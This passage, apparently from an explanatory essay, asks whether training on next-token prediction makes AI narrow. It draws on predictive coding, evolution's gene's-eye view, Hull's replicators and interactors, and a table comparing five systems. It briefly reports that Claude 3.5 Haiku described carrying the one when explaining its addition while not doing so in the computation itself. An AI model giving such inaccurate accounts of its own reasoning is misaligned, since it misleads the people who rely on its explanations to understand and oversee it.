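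Critics of predictive coding have asked why people don't sit in a dark, silent room if brains try to minimise surprise. Defenders reply that we have built-in expectations, such as being fed, so the room would soon become surprising. That answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, since we can describe almost any desire as an expectation. A commenter on Leiter Reports asks whether prediction and reward can account for everything, or whether we also need to model the older and messier systems that influence how people learn and what they want.

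The comparison is also loose because people can move their heads or pick things up to test a prediction, whereas a model in pretraining can't affect the text it is trained on. Alexander calls predictive coding a close but inexact parallel and says his example about addition is oversimplified.

His main conclusion doesn't depend on predictive coding being right. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that does another, so we can't infer that a system is narrow just because it was trained to predict.

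We can't tell from the objective that a model works badly, but we also can't tell that it works as we do. Alexander says that in both people and AI, the level above the strange low-level algorithms looks like "good, normal thinking", and his example is carrying the one. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it explained how it added, but didn't do so in the addition itself.

### Genes and tokens

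Grzankowski and colleagues, who compare "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, also argue that one level of description isn't enough. They note that some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves while disrupting their genome. To explain this, biologists have to consider both selection on the gene, which favours copying, and selection on the whole genome, which favours genes working together.

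Grzankowski and colleagues also use the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators spread. Genes are replicators and organisms are typical interactors. They suggest that tokens are similarly the pieces from which a model assembles larger units, such as a sentence that answers a question. Someone who looks only at the tokens will miss the organisation that makes the sentence an answer.

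They think the parallel goes deeper because a simple form of reinforcement learning has the same mathematics as natural selection. Suppose a learner chooses between responses A and B in proportion to their weights. Both weights start at 1, and the learner adds 1 to a response's weight each time it succeeds. After eight successes with A and none with B, the learner chooses A 90% of the time. We could use the same numbers to describe a population in which type A has grown to 90% because it reproduced more successfully.

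The mathematics fits some post-training better than it fits pretraining, where a model doesn't try out a token and wait for a reward. Training also changes the model's weights, not the tokens, so tokens aren't replicators in Hull's sense. The analogy is still a useful reminder that a system can build something one piece at a time and organise it on a larger scale, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it represented a rhyme before writing the line.

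### Five systems compared

The table applies each answer to five systems. The look-up table is one that covers every conversation up to a fixed length.

| System | Objective | Behaviour | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-text model | Narrow, because its text rewards only chess | Narrow: it plays chess from written moves | Tracks the board and the players' skill, but only for chess |
| GPT-2 | General, because its text demonstrates many tasks | Broad but mostly weak | Little studied here; it often used simple tricks |
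| Reasoning system of 2026 | General in pretraining; later rewards cover tasks that developers chose | Broad and often strong, but uneven | Probably some shared steps alongside shortcuts, judging by earlier Claude models |
| Look-up table | None, since nobody trained it | Broad up to its length limit; it learns nothing new | Not general: no entry helps with any other |
| Person | Disputed: perhaps predicting the senses, within a brain shaped by evolution | Broad, and able to learn new tasks from little experience | A mixture of separate faculties and abilities that combine |
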